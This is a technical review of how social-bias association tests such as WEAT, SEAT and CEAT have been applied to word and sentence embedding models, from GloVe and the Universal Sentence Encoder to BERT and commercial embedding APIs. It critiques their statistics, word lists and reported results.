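USE-DAN scores 1.60 on mental and physical disease, against 1.38 for GloVe and only 0.42 for USE-Transformer. This is the highest of USE-DAN's ten scores, above even flowers and insects. A positive score means that words for mental illness lie closer than words for physical illness to words for temporary things. The word lists come from a psychological study of stigmatising attitudes to depression, so this association is also socially sensitive, but the summary's "ageism, racism and sexism" does not cover it.

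The harmless tests, on flowers and instruments, support the case for the encoders. If the encoders' vectors for isolated words were poor, these scores would be low as well, but both versions come close to GloVe, and USE-Transformer exceeds it on instruments (1.65 against 1.53). These tests use essentially the same 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words as tests 3 and 4, so the low scores on tests 3 and 4 can't be due to the attribute lists failing altogether.

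This control doesn't cover tests 6 to 8, because no harmless test uses the career and family words or the male and female terms. It also doesn't cover the names. "Shereen" and "Wardell" are rare, unlike "rose" and "violin", which appeared often in the encoder's training data. If the encoder has learned little about a name, the name's vector will be partly noise. Noise widens the spread of associations within each list, which lowers d even if the average gap stays the same, because d is the gap divided by the spread.

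### How much could be chance

A d from eight words per list is imprecise, and it is possible to work out roughly how imprecise. When the permutation test reshuffles the target words, the spread of associations over all of them stays the same, because the words themselves don't change. Only the difference between the two lists' averages varies. With n words per list, this gives the reshuffled values of d a standard deviation of

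√(2/n)

For n = 8 the result is 0.50. The formula is exact if d uses the sample standard deviation. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) report in the *Supplementary Materials* to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* that the original code did use the sample version. They also found that Caliskan and colleagues got their p-values by fitting a normal curve to 100,000 random splits, rather than by counting splits.

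The published p-values for the encoder fit the same procedure. USE-DAN's effect size of 1.01 on the age test, divided by 0.50, is 2.02 standard deviations above zero. A normal curve then gives p = 0.022, which matches the March paper. For mathematics and arts, 0.588 divided by 0.50 is 1.18, which gives the published p = 0.12.

With eight words per list, d has to reach about 0.82 to be significant at 0.05. USE-DAN's 0.59 for mathematics would count as a medium effect in an experiment on people, but the test can't distinguish it from zero. For diseases, with six words per list, d has to reach 0.95. "Not significant" in the table therefore often means that the lists were too short to show whether there was an effect. Two standard deviations either side of USE-DAN's 0.02 for career and family give a range of roughly -1 to 1, which excludes GloVe's 1.81 but includes USE-Transformer's 0.95. May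 and colleagues note that such a test can detect bias but can't establish that there is none.

Each p-value in the table compares one embedding's score with zero. None tests the claim that the encoders' associations are weaker than GloVe's, which requires comparing embeddings with each other. The p-values on age, 0.02 for USE-DAN and 0.46 for USE-Transformer, also don't show that those two encoders differ. If each score has an error of about 0.50 and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has an error of √(0.50² + 0.50²) = 0.71. The gap of 0.95 on age is only 1.3 times that, and chance would produce a gap at least as large nearly one time in five. The gap of 0.93 on career and family is no more conclusive.

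GloVe's d on career and family exceeds USE-DAN's by 1.79, or 2.5 times the error, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. This ratio probably understates the evidence for a real difference, because d can't go much above 1.9 with lists this short and scores near that limit vary less. On age, GloVe's d is also higher, but the difference is well within the error.

All the embeddings are tested on the same names, so a proper comparison would pair the results by name. For each name, a researcher could put its associations in the two encoders on a common scale, subtract one from the other, and check whether the differences separate young names from old ones. This would cancel out quirks of individual names that affect both encoders alike, and might detect differences that the rough calculation misses.

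Running many tests also produces some significant results by chance. With seven tests on each of two encoders and a threshold of 0.05, one would expect 0.7 false positives on average if there were no associations. The table has five results below the threshold, three for USE-DAN and two for USE-Transformer, so chance is unlikely to account for all of them, though any single one could be a false positive.

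### Fifty names against 32

The regional-name test used different word lists for GloVe and the encoder. Packer, Halpern and colleagues (2018) published association scores for the encoder in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters*, an April post on a Google developer blog. Below their table, they note that they dropped uncommon words for GloVe, as Caliskan and colleagues had done, but used the full lists for every other model. The papers on the encoder don't mention this difference, but they credit Packer and Halpern with implementing the tests.

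The p-values suggest that the papers used the full lists too. In March, USE-DAN had a d of 0.361 for the IAT's names, with p = 0.035. The formula above gives p = 0.036 for 50 names per list and 0.074 for 32. For the résumé names with the short attribute lists, d was 0.721 and p was 0.015, which fits 18 names per list (0.015) better than 16 (0.021).

The shortened lists appear in *RPAM* (2026), a paper on a newer way to measure associations. Comparing them with the full lists in the 2016 draft shows which names GloVe was not tested on. The 18 missing African American names include Percell, Rasaan, Lashelle and Tashika. Twelve of the 18 are women's names, so the shortened list has 19 men's names and 13 women's, while the full list has 25 of each. The European American names dropped at random include Chip, Amber and Crystal. The encoder ignores capitals, so it treats these three as ordinary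 nouns.

The effect of the extra names on the score is hard to predict. If the rarest ones are outside the vocabulary, their fallback vectors could lean towards either pleasant or unpleasant words, and they may add noise in any case. These names are also the most relevant to the test's purpose, because a person called Lashelle is as exposed to a biased system as one called Jasmine. Dropping them from every model would make the comparison fair but leave the treatment of rare names unexamined.

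A rerun by May and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the effect. Before testing whole sentences, they ran some of the tests on individual words, and for USE-DAN they got the same scores as Google on flowers (1.38) and on career and family (0.02). For the IAT's regional names they got 0.52 instead of 0.36. They seem to have used the shortened list for every model, since their score for GloVe is again 1.41 and their 0.52 was not significant at 0.01, whereas with 50 names it would have been. Differences in the unpleasant words may also have contributed, because the printed versions of that list disagree on two of the 25 words.

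If both models were tested on the same names, the gap between GloVe and USE-DAN would shrink from 1.05 to 0.89. With 32 names per list, the error in this difference is about 0.35, so the gap would still be about 2.5 times the error. The mismatch in the name lists therefore explains only part of the encoder's advantage on this test.

Packer and colleagues were more cautious than the papers in describing their results. They wrote that some models, but not all, reinforced common human biases, and they marked scores as significant only when the p-value was below 0.01, a threshold that none of USE-DAN's scores for names meets. They also warned that low scores can be falsely reassuring. If someone trained a model to remove the negative associations of 50 names on a test list, it would score well but treat other names as before. Later in the post, they tried the embeddings in a film-review classifier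 and a messaging app.

### The explanation by training data and tasks

Cer and colleagues attribute the differences from GloVe to the composition of the training data and the mixture of training tasks. This is plausible because a reply such as "Great, see you at six" fits a message from Emily as well as one from Lakisha, so training to predict replies does little to separate the vectors of the two names. GloVe vectors, by contrast, are derived from the words that surround each name.

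But they did not test the explanation. Besides their data and tasks, GloVe and the encoder differ in architecture, vector length (300 numbers against 512) and treatment of capitals and unknown words. Any of these differences could change the scores. USE-DAN and USE-Transformer were trained on the same kinds of text and on similar tasks, yet their scores still differ on age, careers and diseases. Either the architecture matters as well, or much of the difference is noise.

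The word2vec scores that Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017 are a partial check on whether the encoder's training tasks weakened these associations, because word2vec was trained without any sentence-level tasks. On the IAT's regional names, the résumé names with the short lists, and age, USE-DAN scores no lower overall than word2vec. An embedding can therefore have much weaker associations than GloVe for regional names without any training on replies or inference, and part of the encoder's apparent improvement comes from using GloVe as the only baseline. On the three gender tests, however, word2vec scored about as high as GloVe, and both versions of the encoder score well below that. If the training tasks weakened any of these associations, they most likely weakened the gender ones.

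To separate the effects of the training text and the training tasks, researchers would have to train the same encoder several times, changing only one of the two. They would also need to repeat the training from different random starting points to measure how much the scores vary when nothing else changes. Each association score that Cer and colleagues report comes from a single trained encoder. They averaged their accuracy figures over ten runs, but those runs retrained only the small classifiers on top of the encoder.

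## Sentence templates: the same tests on seven encoders

Google tested its sentence encoder on bare words, but developers mostly use such encoders on longer texts. For their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), May and colleagues put each of the same names and words into several short sentence templates, embedded every resulting sentence, and applied the WEAT formulas unchanged to the sentence vectors.

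Each first name goes into eight templates: "This is Katie", "That is Katie", "There is Katie", "Here is Katie", "Katie is here", "Katie is there", "Katie is a person" and "The person's name is Katie". Attribute words go into templates that suit their grammar, such as "There is love", "They are evil" and "That can kill". May and colleagues call these templates "semantically bleached". Words like "this" and "here" mean little on their own, so most of the difference between two sentence vectors should come from the inserted word.

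### How each encoder yields one vector

The formulas require one vector per sentence, but some of the seven encoders produce one per word. May and colleagues pooled those word vectors using each model's usual method.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Source of the sentence vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | Counts of neighbouring words (GloVe) | Average of the word vectors | 300 |
| InferSent | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Largest value in each dimension | 4,096 |
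| GenSen | Inference, translation, parsing and predicting the next sentence | Vector at the last word | 4,096 |
| USE-DAN | Neighbouring sentences, replies and inference | The network's single output | 512 |
| ELMo | Predicting words forwards and backwards | Average over the words, summed over layers | 1,024 |
| GPT | Predicting the next word | Vector at the last word | 768 |
| BERT (large) | Filling in hidden words and judging whether two sentences are consecutive | Vector of a marker placed before the sentence | 1,024 |

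InferSent, GenSen and ELMo are recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running summary. GPT and BERT use attention. In GPT, each word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it, so only the last vector reflects the whole sentence. In "Katie is here", that vector comes at the end, some distance from the name.

### Correcting for many tests

May and colleagues ran dozens of tests on several versions of these encoders, so some low p-values would occur by chance. They used a threshold of 0.01 with the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which ranks the p-values from lowest to highest. With n tests, the lowest must be below 0.01/n, the next below 0.01/(n − 1), and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, neither that result nor any ranked after it counts as significant.

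No test with eight items per list could have remained significant after this correction, however strong the association. Sixteen names can be split into two lists of eight in 12,870 ways, so p can't be lower than 1/12,870, or about 0.00008. GenSen has a d of 1.84 for bare names with career and family words, which is possible only if the male and female names separate perfectly. Its p-value is therefore the lowest possible for such a test, yet the result was not significant after the correction.

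Templates remove this obstacle by multiplying the items. Eight names in eight templates make 64 sentences per list. By the formula √(2/n), this lowers the standard deviation of the reshuffled values of d from 0.50 for eight bare names to 0.18. The smaller spread helps explain why May and colleagues found more significant associations in sentences, although effect sizes were usually larger for bare words.

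But the permutation test overstates the gain in precision, because it shuffles the sentences as if they were independent, although eight of them use the name Katie. If the vectors of those eight sentences are nearly identical, they contain little more information than one sentence, and the p-value is far too low.

### Flowers, names and careers

The table gives the scores for three of the tests. A dagger marks those that are significant after the correction.

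| Test | Input | CBoW | InferSent | GenSen | USE-DAN | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | Words | 1.50† | 1.56† | 1.24† | 1.38† | -0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | Sentences | 1.56† | 1.65† | 1.22† | 1.38† | 0.42† | 0.81† | 0.62† |
| European American, African American names; pleasant, unpleasant | Words | 1.41† | 1.33† | 1.32† | 0.52 | -0.40 | 0.60 | -0.11 |
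| | Sentences | 0.52† | 1.07† | 0.97† | 0.32 | -0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male, female names; career, family | Words | 1.81 | 1.78 | 1.84 | 0.02 | -0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | Sentences | 1.74† | 1.69† | 1.63† | 0.83† | -0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

InferSent and GenSen are sentence encoders, but they score about as high as GloVe on all three tests with bare words. Both were trained on natural language inference, as USE was, so this training is not enough to weaken these associations.

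Tests with bare words can't show that ELMo, GPT and BERT, the newest models of the time, lack biased associations, even though these models appear the least biased. With bare words, they also show practically no association between flowers and pleasantness. In sentences, all three show the flower association, though with lower scores than the other encoders.

CBoW involves no learning beyond GloVe, so it shows what templates do by themselves. Its score for regional names falls from 1.41 to 0.52, while its career score barely changes. The template words probably add variation unrelated to the names, which raises the spread and lowers d. This would lower d most for associations with a small gap in cosine, and in GloVe the gap for career and family was over three times as large as the gap for the résumé names.

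### The Universal Sentence Encoder in sentences

USE-DAN's career and family score rises from 0.02 for bare names to 0.83 in sentences, the largest rise in the table. Both scores come from the same 16 names, and the male and female names go into the same eight templates, so the templates alone can't create a difference between the two lists. The sentences must bring out a difference between the names that their bare vectors do not show. One possible reason is that the encoder learned mainly from sentences, where a name rarely stands alone, but May and colleagues did not investigate this.

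The 0.83 is significant after the correction, but repeated names can inflate results like this. With only eight independent items per list, it would barely pass the ordinary threshold of 0.05. Even so, a developer could no longer take the 0.02 as a sign that USE-DAN is free of this stereotype.

Putting words in sentences can also lower a score. In a test of male and female names with words for competence and incompetence, USE-DAN scores 1.51 with bare words and 0.25 with the bland templates. The career test uses the same 16 names, so neither form of input is consistently more sensitive.

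USE-DAN scores 0.52 for bare regional names here and 0.36 in the table by Cer and colleagues, and neither paper explains the difference. The shorter name list is still the most likely reason, but the two papers may also have used different releases of the encoder. The code that May, Wang and colleagues published downloads USE when it runs, and the instructions do not specify a release.

### Black women and professional women

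May and colleagues also built tests for two biases that are hard to study with single words. One is the "angry black woman" stereotype, which portrays Black women as loud, hostile and domineering. This stereotype is intersectional, meaning it is about a combination of race and gender and needn't apply to Black people or women in general.

The target lists are 15 first names typical of white women, such as Molly and Claire, and 15 typical of Black women, such as Keisha and Imani. The attributes are 18 adjectives from the stereotype, including "shrill", "argumentative" and "sassy", and 18 rough opposites that one of the researchers chose with a thesaurus. In sentences, the association is significant after the correction for CBoW (0.62), InferSent (0.98) and GenSen (1.05). For ELMo (0.52), it is significant only before the correction. USE-DAN (-0.19), GPT (-0.07) and BERT (-0.17) show no sign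 of the association.

The high scores could reflect either this particular stereotype or a broader association between African American names and unpleasant words. Many of the adjectives, such as "abusive", "obnoxious" and "mean", are unpleasant, and the three encoders that score high here also show the broader association for names of both genders. Comparing Black women with Black men on the same adjectives would have separated the two explanations.

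The other new test concerns a double bind on professional women and follows an experiment by the psychologist Madeline Heilman and colleagues. They found that women who had clearly succeeded in a typically male job came across as less likable than equally successful men, and as less competent when their success was uncertain. May and colleagues turned the first condition into sentences such as "Donna is an engineer with superior technical skills", and compared these with "The engineer is likable" and "The engineer is abrasive". For the second condition, they used "Donna is an engineer" and words for competence and incompetence. They also ran both tests with bare words and in the bland templates, to see whether the job made a difference.

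After the correction, only two scores remain significant, 0.79 for CBoW and 0.83 for GenSen. Both show an association between men's names and competence in the bland templates, which don't mention engineering. In the engineer sentences, BERT scores 1.17 for competence, and InferSent scores 1.42 for competence and 1.33 for likability. These three scores are significant only before the correction. But each name appears in only one engineer sentence, so these tests have eight items per list, too few for any score to remain significant after the correction. The tests therefore don't settle whether the encoders reproduce the double bind.

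### Reasons for doubt

May and colleagues were sceptical of their own results. The tests comparing mathematics and science with the arts should give similar results, since both concern the same stereotype and use lists of the same length. In sentences, CBoW has a p-value of 10^-5 on both tests. But for BERT, p is 10^-5 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, while for GPT it is 0.89 for mathematics and 10^-4 for science. Treating repeated words as independent exaggerates such contrasts, but it doesn't explain why BERT has the lower p-value for mathematics and GPT has the lower one for science.

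ELMo's results on the three tests of regional names were stranger. The lists get shorter from test 3 to test 5, so the evidence should weaken and p should rise, as it does for CBoW. ELMo's p-values fall instead, and in the sentence versions of the tests they are 1, 0.97 and 10^-4. May and colleagues concluded that ELMo gives very different vectors to words that people consider similar, so a list such as "pleasant words" may not form a coherent group for the encoder. A score would then apply only to the exact words and sentences in the test.

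They suggested two causes. The templates may be less neutral than intended, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these encoders, in which case the scores might not carry over to applications. Their warning that a low score doesn't show that a model is unbiased also applies to sentence tests.

At least part of ELMo's behaviour came from a coding error. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran the tests and found that the original program had retrieved ELMo's vectors for characters instead of words. With the right vectors, ELMo's sentence scores rose from 0.42 to 1.18 on flowers, from -0.38 to 0.37 on regional names, and from -0.38 to 1.38 on careers, and all three new scores were significant. They did not rerun tests 4 and 5, so it isn't certain that the reversed pattern disappears, but that pattern is no longer good evidence about ELMo.

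BERT's scores also changed, without any such error. In the comparison by Husse and Spitz, its career score rose from -0.34 to 1.05 and its score for regional names from 0.02 to 0.68. They attribute the increases to their cleaned-up templates and to differences in the version of BERT. If changes that small can turn a slightly reversed stereotype into a strong one, BERT's low scores from 2019 are weak evidence of what the model had learned.

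### Word probabilities instead of cosines

BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, so researchers can read off the probability it assigns to a word in a given position. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used these probabilities to build a test that can measure, for example, how strongly BERT associates "programmer" with men rather than women.

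1. Hide the first word of "he is a programmer" and record the probability of "he" in that place.
2. Hide "programmer" as well and record the probability of "he" again. This is the prior, which reflects how common "he" is in such a sentence regardless of the job.
3. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result.

Suppose the probability of "he" is 0.30 with "programmer" visible and 0.20 with it hidden, while the probability of "she" is 0.05 with it visible and 0.10 with it hidden. The logarithms of the two ratios are log 1.5 = 0.41 and log 0.5 = -0.69, so "programmer" leans towards men by 1.10. Without step 2, every job would seem male because "he" is the more common word.

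Each attribute word gets such a score. The effect size is the difference between the two attribute lists' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across the attribute words. The table compares this effect size with WEAT's on the same five topics, and a dagger marks significance at 0.01.

| Test | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Word probabilities in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
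| Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.54† | 0.67 | 0.87† |
| European American, African American; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89† |
| Male, female; career, family | 1.81† | 0.50 | 1.13† |
| Male, female; mathematics, arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85† |
| Male, female; science, arts | 1.25† | 0.88 | 0.96† |

WEAT gave no significant results for BERT, but a measure based on word probabilities gave significant results on all five tests. Kurita and colleagues, who proposed that measure, conclude that it is more sensitive than WEAT.

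The comparison isn't quite fair because the two methods used different target words. WEAT kept the names from the original tests but dropped any that were missing from BERT's vocabulary, which left only five African American names. The new method replaced the names with phrases such as "black people" and "white people", and the gender lists with words like "he", "she", "men" and "women". In the race test, WEAT's effect size was larger than the new method's (1.00 against 0.89). It probably missed significance because it had so few names to reshuffle, whereas the new method reshuffles the attribute words. The same short list also made GloVe's result non-significant, with a d of 1.01 instead of 1.41. Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024), in *The BIAS Detection Framework*, also note that the new effect size divides by a spread over attribute words and WEAT's by a spread over target words,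 so the columns aren't on the same scale.

When Husse and Spitz repeated the method with similarly simplified lists, the race score held up at 0.91. The scores for flowers (0.41) and careers (0.54) were about half the published ones and not significant. With the full original lists, flowers scored 0.09 and careers 1.00. Keeping nouns in the attribute lists instead of turning them into adjectives raised the simplified flower score to 0.63, which was significant. The method therefore depends as much on word choice as WEAT does. It also needs a model that predicts hidden words, which rules out encoders like USE that return only a vector.

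Kurita and colleagues also applied the method to job titles. Of the titles from the 1,000 best-paid positions in a list of employees of Montgomery County, Maryland, 88.5 per cent leaned male. Most of this may reflect a general tilt towards "he" that the prior did not remove, rather than a link between men and high pay, since 80.0 per cent of positive character traits and 78.9 per cent of negative ones also leaned male.

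They also looked at behaviour by training a classifier on BERT's vectors to decide which of two people, if either, a pronoun refers to. In the training data, 10.3 per cent of male pronouns and 9.8 per cent of female ones referred to neither. The classifier gave "neither" an average probability of 11.5 per cent for male pronouns and 13.9 per cent for female ones, so it was slightly less likely to link female pronouns to either person. The problem was greater in texts on topics that BERT associates with men, but the correlation was weak (0.207).

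### The vector of the word itself

Another option is to keep cosine similarity but change the vector. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) replaced the vector for the whole sentence with the vector for the word being tested and left the rest of SEAT as it was. For "This is Shanice", this is BERT's vector for "Shanice", which also depends on the rest of the sentence.

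Across six models and a larger set of tests, they found 93 cases in which at least one of the two vectors gave a significant association. Only the word vector did in 34 cases, only the sentence vector in 24, and both in 35. In the smaller version of BERT, the career score was -0.74 with the sentence vector and 0.67 with the word vector. The sentence vector would matter more to a developer who compares whole texts, and the word vector to one who labels individual words within a text.

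Tan and Celis also separated race from gender more carefully than the test of the "angry black woman" stereotype does. Using pleasant and unpleasant words, they compared European American men's names with those of three other groups. With the smaller BERT's sentence vectors, d was 0.14 against European American women, 0.94 against African American men, and 1.48 against African American women. Across the models, nearly every significant score for African American women was higher than the corresponding scores for race or gender alone. Race seemed to contribute more than gender, though effect sizes with different spreads can't simply be added.

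Some of their figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. For regional names in sentences, they report 1.04 for the large version of BERT, where May and colleagues found 0.05 with the same kind of sentence vector and largely the same code. They say they used a different implementation of GPT, but don't explain the gap for BERT. Their ELMo scores are also unreliable because of the inherited coding error. Only 8 per cent of their ELMo tests were significant, which they tentatively attribute to how ELMo builds unfamiliar names from their characters.

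### Real sentences instead of templates

People rarely embed sentences like "This is Katie" in practice, and a model may represent the name differently in a sentence about surgery than in one about a party. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, therefore took their sentences from Reddit comments written in 2014. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) treats context as random variation. For every target and attribute word, the program picks a random comment containing the word and takes the word's vector there. It computes d from these vectors and repeats the process to get 10,000 values.

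CEAT combines the values with a random-effects model, a method that medical researchers use to pool trials whose true effects may differ. The result is a weighted average:

combined d = sum of (v_i × d_i) / sum of v_i

The weight v_i is 1 divided by the sum of two variances, one for the uncertainty within sample i and one for how much the effect varies between samples. The table gives some of the combined scores.

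| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments, weapons; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | -0.27 |
| European American, African American names; pleasant, unpleasant | 0.49 | 0.44 | -0.11 | -0.19 |
| Male, female names; career, family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Young, old people's names; pleasant, unpleasant | 0.11 | -0.01 | 0.07 | -0.16 |

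Guo and Caliskan rank ELMo as the most biased model and GPT-2, OpenAI's successor to GPT, as the least. They suggest that the more a model adapts a word's vector to its context, the less room it leaves for a general stereotype. But GPT-2 barely associates flowers with pleasantness and associates weapons with it slightly more than musical instruments, so its low scores on the social tests may only mean that cosines between its word vectors capture little about pleasantness. GPT's results are more informative because it clearly passes both of these harmless tests and still scores close to zero on regional names and age.

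Nearly all the p-values are below 10^-30, even for effects as small as -0.16, because the model treats 10,000 random draws as 10,000 separate studies, although they all reuse the same names. More draws make p smaller, and five results were significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000. The p-values show that the average over Reddit contexts isn't exactly zero, which is of little interest.

The combined scores also depend on which comments the program samples. When Guo and Caliskan used the same sentences for all four models in a second run, BERT's career score fell from 0.92 to 0.41, and GPT-2's score for regional names changed from -0.19 to 0.09.

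Husse and Spitz came closer to the published scores with CEAT than with the other methods, though GPT-2's career score fell from 0.34 to 0.03. They also compared the methods with each other across eight tests. Scores from sentence vectors and from word vectors in the same templates had a correlation of 0.84 in ELMo but -0.44 in BERT. Eight tests are too few to establish that the two kinds of vector give conflicting results, but they don't support using one as a substitute for the other.

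## Audits of embedding models in commercial and open use

Businesses can buy embeddings from companies such as OpenAI, Cohere or Google, or run an open model themselves. Association tests also work on these newer models, but most audits concern gender and occupations.

### OpenAI's statement on bias

*Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's first embedding models. OpenAI trained the models on pairs of neighbouring passages from the internet, in batches of several thousand pairs. Training raised the cosine between passages in the same pair and lowered it between passages from different pairs. May and colleagues' doubts about cosine as a measure matter less for these models, because training adjusts the cosines directly and customers use them to rank texts.

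Neelakantan and colleagues give no association scores for the models in their paper's main text. They cite the earlier studies, accept that embeddings encode discriminatory associations, and advise restricting and monitoring the use of embeddings until better tests exist. They are particularly concerned about uses that affect how resources and opportunities are distributed, which would include hiring.

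An archived version of OpenAI's programming guide, from when text-embedding-ada-002 was the recommended model, reports bias in the company's models. OpenAI tested them with SEAT and with Winogender, a set of sentences for testing whether a program links pronouns to job titles differently for men and women. Their seven tests covered "gendered names, regional names, and some stereotypes". The models associated European American names more strongly with positive sentiment than African American names, and they associated negative stereotypes with Black women.

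The guide gave no scores, so customers could learn the direction of the bias but not its size. It also didn't list the seven tests, though May and colleagues had run dozens. Nor did it explain how OpenAI had applied Winogender to a model that returns only a vector. OpenAI called the tests preliminary and advised customers to run their own.

These results may not describe ada-002. In the same list of limitations, OpenAI wrote that the models had no information about events after August 2020. A table elsewhere in the guide gives August 2020 as the cut-off for OpenAI's first-generation models and September 2021 for ada-002. OpenAI probably wrote the passage for the older models and kept it when ada-002 came out.

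As of June 2026, OpenAI's guide to the third-generation models has no passage on bias. The warning about recent events is still there, in an answer to a frequently asked question. OpenAI also still lists ada-002 in the price table, so someone choosing that model from the newer guide would not learn of the bias that the older one described. The omission doesn't show whether the newer models are less biased, because the guide doesn't report that OpenAI tested them and found no problem.

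### Occupations in nine models

In *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) compared nine models, including ada-002 and products from Amazon, Cohere, AI21 and Voyage AI. For each model and each of nearly 60 occupations, they subtracted the occupation's association with "man" from its association with "woman", and did the same for "boy" and "girl". A positive result means that the model associates the occupation more strongly with the female word.

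Caring and domestic occupations, such as "nurse" and "homemaker", leaned female in most of the models, and "captain" and "manager" often leaned male. A model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had "sheriff" among its most female occupations, but the "zh" in its name marks it as the Chinese-language version, so English job titles were a poor test of it. In Meta's Llama 2, every occupation leaned female, and "construction worker" was among those that leaned most strongly.

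The differences varied widely in size between models. They ran from about -0.02 to 0.02 in Voyage's model, from -0.10 to 0.15 in Amazon's, and from -0.2 to 0.5 in msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5, an open model for search. Rakivnenko and colleagues conclude that some models are much more biased than others and advise businesses to consider this when choosing one.

I would not choose a model on these figures.

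A gap in cosine means little unless the spread of the model's cosines is known. If one model gives most pairs of texts a cosine between 0.70 and 0.80 and another spreads them from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.02 in the first can reorder search results as much as a gap of 0.2 in the second. Rakivnenko and colleagues do not report this spread. WEAT's d would remove the difference in scale, but like the raw gap, it doesn't give a ranking of harm.

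Relying on single words is also risky. In Cohere's model, "cleaner", "accountant" and "lawyer" were closer to "girl" than to "boy", but closer to "man" than to "woman". With one word on each side, a significance test has nothing to reshuffle, and Rakivnenko and colleagues did not run any.

### When most words lean the same way

In *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo at the University of Victoria tested a far larger vocabulary. They embedded the 100,000 most frequent usable words from GloVe's vocabulary with five newer models. They then scored each word with the Single-Category WEAT, using eight female and eight male attribute words. The table shows the percentage of words that leaned female or male, with "strongly" meaning a score of at least 0.8.

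| Model | Female | Strongly female | Strongly male | White rather than Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 53.6 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 95.8 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 62.9 | 20.2 | 6.6 | 80.7 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 33.2 | 8.6 | 23.7 | 85.4 |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 29.3 | 9.3 | 34.5 | 82.1 |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 14.3 | 2.9 | 26.4 | 91.0 |

The figure for BGE-M3 is doubtful because it conflicts with a chart in the same paper, which shows 54 per cent of the model's words leaning male. The chart matches the counts for the other four models.

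Among the 1,000 most frequent words, 71 to 80 per cent leaned male in the Cohere, Google and Microsoft models, close to the 77 per cent that Caliskan reported for older word embeddings. In OpenAI's model, most of these words leaned female, as did most occupations in ada-002 in the comparison of nine models. The occupations in ada-002 still followed stereotypes, with "homemaker", "socialite" and "nurse" leaning female the most and "manager" the least.

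Randomly relabelling the 16 gendered terms would give a word's score a standard deviation of 0.50, by the formula √(2/n), so about 5 per cent of words would reach 0.8 in each direction by chance. The share of strongly male words is barely above that in OpenAI's model (6.6 per cent) but far above it in Google's (34.5 per cent).

The overall male lean also makes findings about particular subjects harder to interpret. Chuthamsatid and colleagues identified 622 words that all five models place near the names of large technology companies. In the Cohere, Google and Microsoft models, 54 to 55 per cent of these words leaned male with a score of at least 0.5, and fewer than 10 per cent leaned female to that degree. But across the whole vocabulary, the male share at that threshold was 50 per cent in Google's model and 51 per cent in Microsoft's. It was 39 per cent in Cohere's, the only one of the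 three in which technology words leaned male much more often than words in general.

The results for race need even more caution. ChatGPT supplied the attribute words, which are mostly nationalities. The White list includes "American", "British" and "Canadian", and the Black list includes "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Kenyan". Frequent words from English-language web pages may lie closer to "American" than to "Congolese" simply because so many of those pages are about America. The audit used no first names, so it can't confirm or contradict what OpenAI wrote about regional names.

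A model's overall tilt toward one sex can also hide an association. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, tested 19 open models on 48 occupations, 18 of them stereotypically female. Uriot put each occupation into a short text about a person's profession and counted how often it lay closer to the expected list of male or female terms. In 13 models, the share of expected results was significantly above one half. Four others scored 0.38, which is the score (18/48) a model gets if all 48 occupations lie closer to the female terms. In such a model, "nurse" could still lean female far more than "miner". WEAT's effect size would detect this difference because a constant tilt doesn't affect it.

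### Job matching and job advertisements

Two audits come from companies in the recruitment business. De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte (2025), in *Unified Work Embeddings*, ran SEAT on a model they had built at TechWolf to match job titles, skills and vacancies. They had built it by further training MPNet, an open general-purpose model, on job data. Their target sentences, such as "The sons are there" and "Here she is", used gendered terms instead of names.

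With career and family words, d was 0.39 both before and after the extra training. With real job titles from engineering and the arts, such as "engine designer" and "sculptor", d rose from 1.16 to 1.57. All four results were significant at the 0.01 level. Training on job data did not remove the association between men and engineering, and may have strengthened it. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) also reports that measured bias increased after one kind of fine-tuning for recruitment.

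The TechWolf model keeps one vector per token (a word or part of a word) instead of one vector for the whole text. To score two texts, it compares every token in one with every token in the other and adds up the cosines, giving the closest matches more weight. SEAT still works on this model because the test's formulas accept any similarity score. De Lange and colleagues also tested versions of the model that compare texts in other ways.

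| How the version compares two texts | Engineering, arts | Career, family |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between averaged vectors | 1.51* | 0.34 |
| Best match for each token | 1.56* | 0.45* |
| Weighted matches, with one text averaged | 1.50* | 0.39* |
| Weighted matches between all tokens | 1.48* | 0.50* |

On careers, whether the association is significant seems to depend on the comparison method. However, De Lange and colleagues trained each version separately, so the training may have caused the differences. The finished model uses the same method as the last row but scores 0.39 on careers instead of 0.50. That gap is over two-thirds as large as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the column. To isolate the method's effect, they would have to apply all four methods to the same trained model.

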